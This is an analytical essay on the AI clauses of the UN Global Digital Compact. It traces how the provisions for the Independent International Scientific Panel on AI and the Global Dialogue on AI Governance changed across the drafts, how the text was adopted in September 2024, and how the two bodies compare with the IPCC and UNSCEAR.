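The Internet Governance Forum (2024), a UN-convened annual meeting open to all stakeholders, was less critical in a letter to the co-facilitators on 19 August. It praised their good faith and supported much of Rev. 3, but called the way the process worked "challenging for all stakeholders".

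Three days later, on 22 August, the technology envoy's office held the first open consultation since May. Speakers read out two-minute statements. DNSRF found the format inadequate because participants could record a position but not debate anything. The timing was also poor, since Rev. 4 went to governments only five days later. The consultation may have influenced some wording, but most of the draft must have been ready by then, after weeks of talks among states.

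DNSRF nevertheless judged that the internet community could accept most of the changes in Rev. 4. It was assessing the clauses on internet governance, where stakeholders had long-standing institutions to defend, and did not assess those on AI. The AI clauses provided for new bodies whose rules were still to be negotiated, so the exclusion of stakeholders mattered less for its effect on the 2024 text than as a precedent for the 2025 negotiation.

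### The adoption on 22 September

Governments had annexed the Compact to the Pact for the Future, so its adoption now depended on the Pact's. According to ABC News' *UN nations endorse a 'Pact of the Future'*, Guterres came to the Summit with three speeches: one for approval, one for rejection and one in case the result was unclear.

The official record, United Nations' *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), shows that the Assembly had two documents before it on the morning of Sunday 22 September. One was the draft resolution containing the Pact and its annexes. The other was a late amendment from Russia, which Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria co-sponsored. (Mwangi and colleagues also list Venezuela as a co-sponsor.) The amendment's main paragraph would have stated that the UN "shall not intervene" in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, a rule already in Article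 2(7) of the Charter.

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, complained that dissatisfied countries had been refused further negotiations. The amendment also asked the UN to avoid duplicating work, according to the German broadcaster DW, and affirmed that deliberation between governments should take precedence. A United Nations (2024) news report described this last point as an attempt to reduce the role of civil society and business. The amendment, as described in these accounts, did not directly concern AI. But if the Assembly had accepted it, states that wanted a Dialogue mainly for governments could have cited it in the 2025 negotiations.

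The Assembly set the amendment aside without voting on its content, by passing a no-action motion that the Republic of the Congo proposed on behalf of the African Group. Mexico seconded the motion and argued that Russia had not raised the amendment during the negotiations. Mexico's representative said that it had wanted changes of its own but had accepted the text as a foundation. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, according to *Seventy-ninth Session* (2024), the UN's press coverage of the meeting. Besides Russia and its five co-sponsors, only Sudan voted against.

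Mwangi and colleagues describe this as a vote on the amendment, and DW attributes the motion to the Democratic Republic of the Congo instead of the neighbouring Republic of the Congo. The UN's coverage is more reliable on both points. Because the vote was on a procedural motion, the abstentions by China, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and 12 other states do not show what those states thought of the Compact. The next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the Compact and repeated that the UN should be the main channel for digital governance.

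After the motion passed, the Secretariat pointed out changes in the draft concerning cost. The Secretary-General would submit proposals for the necessary resources in 2025 and later years. The Assembly then adopted the Pact, and with it the Compact, without a vote.

Mwangi and colleagues reported that Guterres called the result the first "truly universal agreement" on the governance and risks of AI. At least two governments qualified that claim. Vershinin, who objected to the Pact as a whole, had warned that Russia would distance itself from the consensus if the Assembly did not include Russia's amendment, and DW reported that Russia did so.

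Argentina's statement explicitly covered the Compact too. Its foreign minister, Diana Mondino, told the Summit that her government had reservations and objections to many points of the Pact "and its annexes", according to the Argentine Foreign Ministry's *UN General Assembly* (2024). She said that the previous administration had begun the negotiations and that other participants had not always taken up Argentina's proposals, so Argentina would take "a separate path". She did not single out the AI clauses. According to Chequeado's *Pact for the future* (2024), an Argentine fact-check, the UN confirmed that Argentina took part in the adoption and dissociated itself only afterwards. The dissociation had no immediate legal effect and did not prevent the Assembly from going ahead with the Panel and the Dialogue.

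## The clause on the scientific panel

In paragraph 56(a) of the Compact, governments promise to create the Panel in a single clause of about 40 words. *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, a page from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reproduces the clause. The Panel will be "within the United Nations", multidisciplinary and geographically balanced. Its one task is to promote "scientific understanding" by assessing AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, and it must draw on existing work. In April 2024 governments were considering a longer clause with a reporting schedule and several other tasks, but nearly all of that detail was gone by July.

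### Recommendation 1

The Advisory Body's final report came too late to shape this clause, but it shows what a fuller promise could have contained. In recommendation 1, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence proposed a panel of experts from many disciplines, who would serve voluntarily and in a personal capacity. They would publish:

- an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, showing where scientists agree about trends and where they need more research
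- quarterly digests on how AI could help to achieve the SDGs, especially in neglected areas of public interest
- ad hoc reports on emerging issues, above all new risks and serious gaps in governance

The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel mainly because companies with expensive AI labs know much more about the technology than most governments do. It also thought the UN could offer researchers from rival countries and companies a "safe harbour" to compare findings. Staff from the proposed AI office and UN agencies would support the experts, who would work with outside organisations such as the OECD.

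The Advisory Body named two precedents, the IPCC and the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). Governments have more control over the IPCC's reports. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explains that representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and that a full cycle typically takes five to seven years. In UNSCEAR, governments supply data and review drafts, but they do not approve the reports. The Advisory Body did not choose outright between these models, but its panel looks more like UNSCEAR, because it wanted the panel to "operate independently" and recommendation 1 includes no approval by governments.

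### The clause from draft to draft

The table follows the clause through the drafts of the Compact. The column on independence shows which noun the word "independent" described.

| Draft of the Compact | Link to the UN | "Independent" | Subject of assessments | Reports | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 49(a) | "under the auspices of" | The assessments | Risks and opportunities | Every six months, plus early warning | Methods, definitions and taxonomies; academic partnerships |
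| Rev. 1, 53(a) | "under the auspices of" | The assessments | Risks and opportunities, for AI and other emerging technologies | Yes, with no interval | Methods, definitions and taxonomies; mitigation measures |
| Rev. 2, 54(a) | "under the auspices of" | The assessments | Impacts and risks, for AI alone | Annual | Finding gaps in knowledge, and emerging opportunities and challenges |
| Rev. 3, 55(a) | "within" | The panel | Impacts, risks and opportunities | None | None |
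| Rev. 4 | Almost certainly as in the final text | | | | |
| Final text, 56(a) | "within" | Part of the panel's name | Impacts, risks and opportunities | None | None |

Under the United Nations zero draft, the panel would report twice a year, warn governments early when necessary, and help develop common definitions of AI and common methods for assessing it. In the first revision (Rev. 1), the co-facilitators dropped the early warnings and the six-month interval, but they also asked the panel to contribute to "mitigation measures", meaning ways of reducing risk. This would have taken the panel beyond assessment. Scientists can compare measures that others have proposed without becoming policymakers, but they would find it harder to stay out of policy while helping to develop them.

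In Rev. 2, the United Nations draft of 26 June, the co-facilitators added annual reports and geographic balance, and removed the work on methods, definitions and mitigation. Digital Watch listed these deletions at the time but gave no reasons. The loss of the definitions may matter because, as the Advisory Body later pointed out, the organisations writing AI standards have no agreed meaning for words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". Laws depend on such definitions, so some governments may have been reluctant to let a UN panel supply them, though that is a guess.

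The clause had almost reached its final form by Rev. 3, the United Nations draft of 11 July. States then broke silence. That evening Disspain (2024), in *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance*, a message to an ICANN mailing list, named the objectors as the Group of 77, India, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, the "EC" (presumably the EU), "CANZ" (Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and others. This supports Surasky's list of objectors and adds India, Russia and the United Kingdom. The only substantive difference between the clause in Rev. 3 and the final version is the position of the word "independent", so any state that did object to the panel clause obtained very little change.

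The co-facilitators must have moved that word by Rev. 4, on 27 August. States broke silence on Rev. 4 too, according to DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024), a bulletin from the registry for Germany's .de domain. The next version, dated 6 September, was still nearly identical. In Alexander's *Latest on GDC* (2024), another thread on the ICANN list, a US State Department official wrote that the co-facilitators had changed only two paragraphs. A second subscriber, who had seen a comparison, identified them as 29(d), on internet shutdowns, and 31(f), where one word changed. Neither concerns the panel. The official added that most delegations did not want to reopen the Compact, so the clause in Rev. 4 was very likely the one the Assembly adopted.

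The drafts include no explanation of the edits, so any account of the motives is an inference from the wording and from what delegations said in April.

### Where the Panel sits

Until Rev. 3, the panel was to be "under the auspices of the UN". An organisation can lend its auspices to a body it does not own, so governments could arguably have kept that promise by having the UN endorse a panel hosted elsewhere, for example by an association of scientific academies. The later wording, "within the United Nations", rules that out. It required the Panel to be a UN body, which the General Assembly had the power to create, fund and alter.

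The difference between the older phrase "under the auspices of the United Nations" and "United Nations-hosted" is easy to overstate. The Advisory Body used both for the same panel, so its members evidently thought the older phrase already implied a home in the UN.

The new wording suited states that wanted the UN to lead on AI governance. It may also have suited those that had worried about new institutions, because a panel inside the UN might share existing staff and offices instead of being a separate organisation. The co-facilitators made the same substitution in the clause on the Dialogue in the same draft, so their reason probably had little to do with how scientists should work.

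Paragraph 4 restricts the Compact to the "non-military domain", which limits the Panel's subject too. In Rev. 2, the co-facilitators applied this limit only to particular passages, including one on safe and trustworthy AI. In Rev. 3, they moved it to the opening paragraphs so that it covers the whole Compact. Negotiators repeated the limit a year later in Rev. 4 of UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, a July 2025 draft that restricted the activities of both the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain.

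The Compact does not define that domain. After Alexander shared Rev. 4 of the Compact on a mailing list, subscribers asked whether "military" included intelligence work, national security in general, or the use of soldiers against civil unrest. They got no clear answer. This matters in practice for a panel on AI because the same model can write software for a hospital or an army. Under a narrow reading of "military", the Panel may assess the model and leave out its military uses, but a broad reading would require it to avoid some of the most serious risks.

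### Who sits on it

"Multidisciplinary" first described the assessments, but Rev. 3 applied it to the Panel instead. A small group of computer scientists could write a multidisciplinary assessment by reading the literature on law and economics, whereas a multidisciplinary panel needs members from several fields. The clause does not specify which fields, so a panel of machine-learning researchers and one economist would fit it poorly but would not obviously breach it.

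The word "independent" first described the assessments, then the panel, and finally became part of the panel's name. Rev. 3 applied it to the panel and also placed the panel "within" the UN, and the two changes may be connected. A body inside the UN depends on governments for its existence and most of its support, and a negotiator uneasy about this could have asked for independence to offset it.

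The word "Independent" is harder to lose from the Panel's name than it would be from a descriptive sentence, because negotiators repeat the full name whenever they refer to the Panel, as they did at the beginning of the July 2025 draft. The IPCC's name, by contrast, begins with "Intergovernmental". A state that wanted government delegates to approve the Panel's findings line by line would have had to explain how an independent panel could work that way.

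The Compact does not specify whether the Panel should be independent of governments, AI companies, the UN Secretariat or all three. The Advisory Body had asked for experts serving in a personal capacity, which at least means that they do not take instructions from an employer. The Compact contains neither this condition nor any rule on conflicts of interest. These omissions matter in AI because many of the leading researchers work for the companies whose products they would be assessing.

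The phrase "balanced geographic representation" entered the clause in Rev. 2 and stayed. It was probably a response to the Group of 77, which had asked in April for all countries to take part on equal terms. In Rev. 2 the co-facilitators also called for the "full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries" in AI governance. But balance can mean equal numbers from each of the UN's regional groups, numbers in proportion to population, or that no region dominates. The choice makes a large difference because so much of the expertise is in the United States and China.

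There is also some tension between "representation" and "independent". An expert who serves in a personal capacity does not represent a country, so a Kenyan scientist on the Panel has no duty to present Kenya's views. The two words are compatible only if representation means that members come from different places and know different conditions. In that sense, geographic balance can improve the science, because an AI system that works well in one language or health service may fail in another.

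### What it has to produce

The Panel's purpose is to "promote scientific understanding". Earlier drafts of the Compact had referred to "scientific consensus", though never in the panel clause. In the zero draft, effective AI governance was meant to promote consensus, and in Rev. 1 consensus was one of several general aims. The co-facilitators replaced it with "understanding" in the general aims of Rev. 2. In Rev. 3 they added the new phrase to the panel clause as well.

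If a UN panel reports a scientific consensus on a danger, a government that does nothing has to justify itself. "Understanding" creates less pressure, since people can understand a dispute without settling it. States that disagree about how far to regulate AI had an obvious interest in the softer word, but no public record shows that any of them asked for it.

There are also good scientific reasons for the change. Pouget and colleagues observe that the areas of agreement and disagreement about AI keep shifting as the technology advances. A duty to promote consensus might push panel members to agree too soon or settle on something bland. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about the effects of climate change for the sake of political compromise. The Advisory Body avoided this problem in recommendation 1 by asking its panel to *identify* areas of consensus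 and areas that need more research. The Panel may do the same under 56(a), but governments did not require it.

The Panel must pursue understanding through "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". The zero draft oddly attached "scientific" to risk and "evidence-based" to opportunity, but the adopted text applies "evidence-based" to all three. That word may also be more useful than "scientific" in this field, where researchers often publish important results without peer review, and the clause does not confine the Panel to peer-reviewed papers.

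Rev. 2 dropped opportunities from the assessments but kept a separate task of finding "emerging opportunities". Rev. 3 put opportunities back into the assessments. Both rich and poor countries had reason to want this. The United States had asked in April for more emphasis on what AI could do for the SDGs, and developing countries were at least as worried about missing AI's benefits as about its dangers. The Panel now has to divide its time between risks and opportunities. Governments did not give risks priority over opportunities, or advanced AI priority over older and simpler systems.

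The most striking deletion came in Rev. 3, which dropped the reports and kept only the word "assessments". An assessment normally leads to a document of some kind. But governments did not require the Panel to publish one or set how often it should, so two assessments ten years apart would have satisfied the wording.

The plan to leave details to the later negotiation under paragraph 57 can only partly explain why the reports were dropped. The zero draft also provided for a later negotiation on the panel's terms of reference, yet it specified the six-month interval. By July the co-facilitators were preparing a draft to put under the silence procedure, and they removed specifics in several places. They cut the word "annual" from the clause on the Dialogue, and in an unrelated paragraph they replaced a target of basic digital skills for at least 80 per cent of people with "maximum coverage".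 The reports seem to have been cut as part of the same edits, and they would also have cost money.

Rev. 1 had dropped the early warnings much earlier, and nothing replaced them. In September, the Advisory Body tried to restore something similar by proposing ad hoc reports on new risks. Under paragraph 56(a), the Panel may warn governments about a sudden danger, but it has no duty to do so and no procedure for it.

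Finally, the Panel must draw on "existing national, regional and international initiatives and research networks". In the zero draft, it would have drawn only on national and regional horizon scanning. The co-facilitators added research networks in Rev. 2, and "existing" and "international" in Rev. 3. They also dropped horizon scanning. The additions address the complaint, common in April, that the UN might duplicate work done elsewhere. They also suggest that the Panel will mainly bring together other people's research, though the wording does not forbid original studies.

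The Panel cannot demand information. Much of the best data on advanced AI, such as companies' internal test results and product usage figures, is proprietary. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries could collect such data and anonymize it before passing it on. The Compact includes no such arrangement, so Panel members depend on what companies choose to share.

### One assessment or two

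A scientific assessment of AI already existed when governments were writing 56(a). At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, had commissioned the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, and an interim version came out in May 2024. It covered only the risks of general-purpose AI. An advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and dissent, but Bengio had full editorial control. Ireland's representative objected that the tone was "excessively negative".

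Pouget and colleagues asked how this report and the UN's planned panel should fit together. Their paper grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. They argued that no single assessment could do everything governments wanted, because the requirements conflict:

- To win support around the world, an assessment has to cover the benefits of AI and its economic effects, but a broad report takes longer to write and offers more to disagree about.
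- Governments are more likely to act on findings that they helped to write, but their involvement slows the work and may weaken the conclusions.
- Peer-reviewed research is the most reliable, but it leaves out much of what companies know about their newest systems.

They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one, covering many risks and benefits, over a cycle of several years. Scientists and governments would write it together, roughly as they do in the IPCC. The process would be useful in itself, because officials who have argued over a text for years know one another and have a stake in the result. Pouget and colleagues did not want the UN to copy UNSCEAR for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable, unlike AI, and because UNSCEAR has only 31 member countries and stays away from the economic benefits of nuclear technology.

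The other report would cover only the risks of advanced AI and appear at least once a year. Independent scientists would have the final say over its contents. Governments might endorse the list of questions but would not edit the answers. Pouget and colleagues thought the UN a poor host for this report, because it lacked the technical staff and because a political process run alongside the report could compromise the scientists' independence. They considered three other hosts. The new network of government AI safety institutes had expertise but few member countries. The OECD had long experience of annual technical reports but was unlikely to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was more inclusive but often depended on funding for single projects.

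The two groups would not have to wait for each other, but they would stay in touch through shared advisers, observers at each other's meetings, and perhaps a formal UN request for the annual report.

The argument about conflicting requirements is convincing, but the proposed remedy is less so, at least on the UN side. If the UN had started an IPCC-style cycle in 2025 and kept to the IPCC's usual pace, its first full report would have appeared between 2030 and 2032. Any account it gave of AI's capabilities would have been years out of date, and governments would meanwhile have relied on the other report, which most of them would have had little part in. This would have recreated the complaint about representation that led to the Panel. Pouget and colleagues saw the danger and advised the UN not to depend too heavily on the outside report. They also conceded that if only one process were possible,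 a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the best choice.

Their paper came out on 27 August, the same day as Rev. 4, so it cannot have influenced the panel clause, which was nearly settled in July. The paper was also slightly out of date, because it describes drafts of the Compact in which the panel would produce annual assessments of AI's risks. That was true of Rev. 2 but not of Rev. 3.

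In the final clause, governments combined features of both proposed reports. The panel's broad subject, geographic balance and place inside the UN match the Carnegie paper's UN report, while its independence and the word "Scientific" in its name match the other report. Pouget and colleagues had specifically warned against a scientist-led process inside the UN, which they thought might dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy of involving every government.

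But governments had not entirely ruled out the Carnegie plan. By deleting the annual reports, they had made a cycle of several years possible again. States could still be given a role in approving the Panel's work, though the Panel's name made that awkward. And since the Panel must draw on existing international initiatives, it could use a separate report on advanced AI as long as someone else paid for it. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) reports that the Assembly chose a Panel of 40 members in August 2025. This is a committee of experts, much closer in form to UNSCEAR than to the IPCC, which has 195 member governments.

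## The clause on the global dialogue

Paragraph 56(b) of the Compact, on the Dialogue, is even shorter than the clause on the Panel. In just over 30 words, governments commit to "initiate" the Dialogue "within the United Nations", to involve "Governments and all relevant stakeholders", and to hold it in the margins of existing UN meetings. They do not specify what the Dialogue is for, how often it should meet or what it should produce. Earlier drafts included a purpose and an annual meeting, but none required the meeting to end with a report or declaration.

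### Recommendation 2

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence had a much fuller plan for such a forum. In recommendation 2, it proposed a "policy dialogue" that would meet twice a year on the margins of existing UN meetings. One meeting could focus on AI's opportunities and the other on its risks. Each session would have one part for governments to present their national approaches and another for stakeholders, especially technology companies and civil society, to contribute their expertise.

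The dialogue would have four tasks:

1. Share best practices on AI governance that support both development and human rights.
2. Promote a common understanding of how companies and public bodies put governance measures into practice, so that different countries' rules can work together.
3. Share information, voluntarily, about significant AI incidents that stretched or exceeded a state's capacity to respond.
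4. Discuss the scientific panel's reports "as appropriate".

Incident sharing was the boldest of these, and no draft of the Compact included it. A forum that meets every six months cannot coordinate an emergency response, so governments would mostly have used it to learn from past incidents, and they could have kept quiet about embarrassing ones. But the Advisory Body hoped that regular talks between countries that are not like-minded would help them cooperate in a global crisis, and comparing past incidents would have been one way to practise.

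The Advisory Body took the relationship between the IPCC and the UN Climate Change Conference as its model for the panel's reports. Governments at that conference can ask the IPCC for a report and then use it in their negotiations. In Paris in 2015, for example, they invited the IPCC to study the effects of 1.5°C of global warming, and the IPCC published its report in 2018.

The Advisory Body also listed UN offices that could brief the dialogue, including the Office for Disarmament Affairs on military AI. Governments excluded that subject by limiting the whole Compact to the non-military domain.

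### From safety experts to all stakeholders

The table follows the clause on the dialogue through the drafts of the Compact.

| Draft of the Compact | Who takes part | Where | How often | Purpose | Role of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 49(b) | Experts from civil society, academia, the technical community, companies and government AI safety institutes | Not specified | Annually | Shared understandings, safety standards, best practices and partnerships | None |
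| Rev. 1, 53(b): "International Contact Group" | Government experts responsible for AI safety and governance, with support from stakeholders | In the margins of major UN meetings | Annually | Shared understandings of safety and risk management; good practices on safety | None |
| Rev. 2, 54(b) | Member states, with input from stakeholders | "Could" be in the margins of major UN meetings and the AI for Good Summit | Annually | Shared understandings and best practices | Its reports "would" inform the dialogue |
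| Rev. 3, 55(b) | Governments and all relevant stakeholders | "Will" be in the margins of existing UN meetings | Not specified | None | Its work "could" inform the dialogue |
| Rev. 4 | Almost certainly as in the final text | | | | |
| Final text, 56(b) | Governments and all relevant stakeholders | "Will" be in the margins of existing UN meetings | Not specified | None | None |

In the United Nations zero draft, the dialogue was a meeting of specialists. Governments would send staff from their AI safety institutes "or other equivalent offices" to meet with experts from companies, universities and civil society. One of their tasks was to promote safety standards developed through "national AI Safety Summits" and related processes.

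Under this plan, a UN forum would have promoted standards that most UN members had no part in writing, because few countries had a safety institute and most had not attended the Bletchley summit. AI governance had come to the UN because of complaints about this kind of exclusion. The next draft of the clause did not mention the safety summits.

That draft, Rev. 1, replaced the dialogue with an International Contact Group. In diplomacy, a contact group is usually a small, informal set of states that work together on one problem, often a war. The draft set no limit on the group's size, but the name suggested something closer to a working group than to a forum for 193 countries. The group's members would be the officials responsible for AI safety and governance. Stakeholders would no longer be members but would support the group from outside, partly through ITU's annual AI for Good Summit.

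A contact group might have been more useful for safety. Officials who do the same job in different countries can compare tests and procedures in detail, and they are likely to know whom to call when something goes wrong. But most developing countries had no such officials in 2024, and civil society groups and companies would have lost their seats.

The co-facilitators dropped the contact group in Rev. 2, the United Nations draft of 26 June. They brought back the name "dialogue" and opened it to member states in general, so a government could send a diplomat or a minister instead of a safety expert. They also widened the subject. The word "safety" appears four times in the zero draft's clause, three times in Rev. 1 and not at all from Rev. 2 onwards. Rev. 2 also removed the clause's references to human rights law.

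Both subjects remain elsewhere in the AI objective, so delegations can raise them at the Dialogue, but 56(b) does not put them on the agenda.

In Rev. 3, the United Nations draft of 11 July, the co-facilitators brought stakeholders back as participants and removed both the purpose and the word "annual". They may have deleted "annual" as a concession to states that had doubts about permanent structures, such as the United Kingdom. Governments promised to "establish" the Panel but only to "initiate" the Dialogue, and a single meeting could arguably have fulfilled that second promise. However, the plural "conferences and meetings" at the end of the clause suggests that governments expected more than one.

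### "Governments and all relevant stakeholders"

The phrase gives companies, civil society, academia and the technical community a stronger position than they had in Rev. 2. Under that draft, member states would have held the dialogue and stakeholders would only have provided "inputs", which they could have done in writing. Under 56(b), a Dialogue for governments alone would breach the commitment.

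However, "involving" stakeholders does not mean treating them as equals. A UN meeting can involve them by letting them speak whenever governments do, giving them a separate session, or allowing them two minutes each at the end of the day. In paragraph 6 of Rev. 3, governments committed to work with stakeholders "within their respective roles and responsibilities", a phrase that states often use to keep decisions for themselves.

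The word "relevant" leaves open who decides which organisations qualify. At many UN meetings, a single government can object to a particular group's participation, and nothing in 56(b) prevents such a rule. The rule would matter most for human rights organisations that criticise how a government uses AI, for example in surveillance. Companies have a place at the Dialogue but no duty to attend, although they know more than anyone else about the systems under discussion.

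The co-facilitators restored the mention of stakeholders to the clause just as stakeholders lost access to the negotiation, so the organisations that would take part in the Dialogue had little chance to ask for a clearer role in it.

### "In the margins"

Most of the clause became vaguer from draft to draft, but the rule on where to meet became stricter. The zero draft had no such rule. Rev. 1 said the contact group would meet in the margins of major UN meetings, Rev. 2 made this optional, and Rev. 3 made it compulsory and added the word "existing".

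The rule saves money because delegates to a large UN meeting have already paid for their travel, and the UN has already arranged the rooms and interpreters. This helps small states, which may have one diplomat to cover all digital policy. It also partly addressed the objections that governments had raised in April to new institutions, because the Dialogue would not need its own conference.

The disadvantage is that the host event affects who attends the Dialogue and how much attention they can spare for it. Engineers and companies go to the AI for Good Summit in Geneva, whereas presidents and foreign ministers go to the opening of the General Assembly in New York. UN headquarters also restricts who can enter.

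The Advisory Body had been less strict, suggesting only that a policy dialogue "could begin" on the margins of other meetings. That wording would have let the dialogue grow into a separate conference if it proved useful. A separate conference would break the commitment in paragraph 56(b), though the Assembly could decide otherwise in a later resolution.

The Compact also doesn't define how closely the Dialogue must be tied to the larger meeting that hosts it. A one-hour side event during that meeting would count, and a conference of several days in the same city and week probably would too. In 2025, governments agreed on an annual meeting of up to two days, which is near the larger end of this range.

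### How far paragraph 55(b) supplies a purpose

The missing purpose is most likely in paragraph 55, where governments list four things they will do about AI governance. Under 55(b), they will support the interoperability and compatibility of different approaches "through sharing best practices and promoting common understanding". Paragraph 56 begins "We therefore commit to", which presents the Panel and the Dialogue as the means to those ends.

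The drafting history supports this reading. In Rev. 2, the dialogue clause itself included the purpose of building "shared understandings and emerging best practices". The equivalent of 55(b) in that draft mentioned neither. In Rev. 3, the co-facilitators deleted the purpose from the dialogue clause and put almost the same words into the list of aims one paragraph earlier, so they seem to have moved it rather than dropped it.

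The clause lost its reference to safety in the move. Until Rev. 2, the equivalent of 55(b) would have had governments support "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management". The new wording on best practices and common understanding replaced that passage. Interoperable safety standards would have required governments to agree on something, whereas they can share best practices without changing what they do.

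The wording is also close to recommendation 2, whose first two tasks are to share best practices and to promote common understandings. Rev. 3 came out ten weeks before the Advisory Body's final report, so the Body's members may have borrowed from the draft, or the negotiators may have heard about the members' plans. Both phrases are so common in UN documents that the similarity could also be a coincidence.

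Paragraph 55(b) is still a weak basis for a mandate. Governments could carry it out without any Dialogue by sharing best practices through ITU, UNESCO or direct talks. It also does not limit what the Dialogue may discuss. Participants could reasonably take up other aims in paragraph 55, such as capacity-building or the transparency and human oversight of AI systems.

The Compact links the Panel to the aim in 55(a) more firmly than it links the Dialogue to the aim in 55(b). The co-facilitators repeated the phrase "scientific understanding" from 55(a) in 56(a) as the Panel's purpose, but they repeated nothing from 55(b) in the clause on the Dialogue. It is still fair to infer that governments wanted the Dialogue to compare national approaches to AI, but a state that preferred another agenda in 2025 could have argued for it without contradicting the Compact.

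### How the Dialogue lost its link with the Panel

The zero draft and Rev. 1 did not link the dialogue to the Panel. Under Rev. 2, the Panel's annual reports would inform the dialogue. In Rev. 3, the co-facilitators removed the mention of the reports and weakened "would" to "could", so the dialogue "could be informed by the work" of the Panel. The adopted clause on the dialogue doesn't mention the Panel.

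The co-facilitators almost certainly deleted the link in Rev. 4, on 27 August. The link was in Rev. 3 but is missing from the final text, and the changes after Rev. 4 did not touch the AI clauses. DENIC described Rev. 4 as only slightly different from Rev. 3, but the later changes were even smaller.

Alexander was probably using the name from Rev. 2 out of habit when she shared Rev. 4 and wrote that "the new AI panel and annual dialogue remain". Her wording could mean that the co-facilitators had restored the older, fuller clause, but the adopted text has no "annual" either, and nobody reported the word's removal in September.

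No public record shows who wanted the link removed. States that valued the Panel's independence may have wanted to keep it away from a political meeting, where governments might pressure its members before they reported. States wary of regulation may have worried that scientific findings about a danger could dominate the meeting's agenda.

In practice, the August deletion changed less than the July edit, which had replaced "would" with "could". "Would" had created at least an expectation that the Panel's findings would be part of the discussion. Delegates can read a scientific report at any meeting, so deleting "could" only removed a permission they didn't need.

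Governments therefore created two bodies in the Compact without connecting them. The Panel could publish an assessment that no government had to discuss, and the Dialogue could meet before the Panel had written anything. Participants in the Dialogue had no way to put questions to the Panel, whereas governments at the climate conference can put questions to the IPCC. In April, Costa Rica had asked who would take the decisions that the two bodies were meant to inform. By September, it was also uncertain whether one body would inform the other.

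Governments later fixed this in resolution 79/325, which provides for the Panel to present its annual report at the Dialogue. They could do so because paragraph 57 had sent the rules for both bodies to the same negotiation, under the same co-facilitators.

### Does the UN need another forum?

Many critics of the Dialogue thought it would repeat work done elsewhere, which was also a wider worry about the Compact. According to the DNS Research Federation (2024), speakers at the open consultation of 22 August emphasised their commitment to existing forums such as the Internet Governance Forum, and several asked governments not to set up parallel processes.

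The Advisory Body usually replied that most countries had no seat in the main AI initiatives outside the UN. That reply doesn't apply to forums inside the UN, which are open to all countries. The Advisory Body itself named four that already discussed AI policy: the AI for Good meeting, the Internet Governance Forum, UNESCO's Global Forum on AI Ethics, and the eWeek organised by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency.

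On 10 July 2025, while governments were still negotiating the rules for the Dialogue, ITU held an "AI Governance Dialogue" in Geneva as part of the AI for Good Summit. Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, wrote that ITU had organised it with 53 UN entities and that participants came from around 170 countries and included ministers, companies, academics and civil society. It is hard to tell from 56(b) and 55(b) what the new Dialogue was supposed to do that this event did not.

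The best argument for the Dialogue is that its mandate comes from the General Assembly, where all member states negotiate the rules. Each UN agency approaches AI from its own field, such as telecommunications, education or trade, and the Advisory Body argued that none therefore covers the subject as a whole. The agency that organises an event also has a large say in its agenda and speakers. The General Assembly mandate is an advantage for countries that want the UN to take the lead on AI, but it doesn't reduce the number of meetings that a small delegation has to attend.

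### Can a forum without binding rules achieve much?

The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil society organisations, made the opposite criticism in August 2024, that a forum with no path to binding rules would achieve little. The text supports this criticism, because paragraph 56(b) gives participants in the Dialogue no power to adopt anything. Governments could meet every year, describe their national policies and leave without agreeing on anything.

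The Advisory Body's comparison with climate policy strengthens this criticism. The climate conference can use the IPCC's findings because it is the governing body of a treaty, where states can take decisions and negotiate further agreements, as they did in Paris. The Dialogue has no equivalent AI treaty behind it, so even a close link with the Panel would not have made the two bodies work as the IPCC and the climate conference do.

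Supporters of the Dialogue can reply that talks may influence national law without a treaty. The Advisory Body expected governments and companies to update their own rules after learning how others dealt with the same problems, and it thought talks would make a regulatory race to the bottom less likely. Such influence is plausible for countries that are writing their first AI laws and want examples to copy, but much less so where competing countries or companies think they gain from weaker rules, since they can take part in the talks without changing those rules.

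A second reply is that nothing stronger could have passed by consensus, since several rich countries had reservations about new institutions, even ones without powers. If governments later want a treaty, the General Assembly can open negotiations whether or not the Dialogue recommends it. The need for consensus is a good explanation for the weak clause, but it hardly shows that the Dialogue will be useful. Still, the Global Digital Justice Forum did not boycott the Dialogue and, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on AI governance*, was one of the groups that jointly wrote a report on the first meeting.

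A Dialogue with a task of its own would have partly satisfied both the critics of duplication, who wanted governments to do less, and the Global Digital Justice Forum, which wanted them to do more. Recommendation 2 contained two good candidates for that task. One was discussing the Panel's reports, which no other forum had the job of doing because the Panel was new. The other was sharing information about serious incidents, which would have given governments something concrete to do without a treaty. The text included discussion of the reports in June, but negotiators had deleted it by September, and they never included sharing information about incidents.

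## What became of the other five recommendations

Governments promised to create the Panel and the Dialogue, though they promised much less from both than the Advisory Body wanted. They made no such promise in the Compact about the other five recommendations, which were a standards exchange, a capacity development network, a fund, a data framework and an AI office. They did ask for a proposal for a digital office, which opened within months, and for ideas about financing, which had not led to a fund by early 2026.

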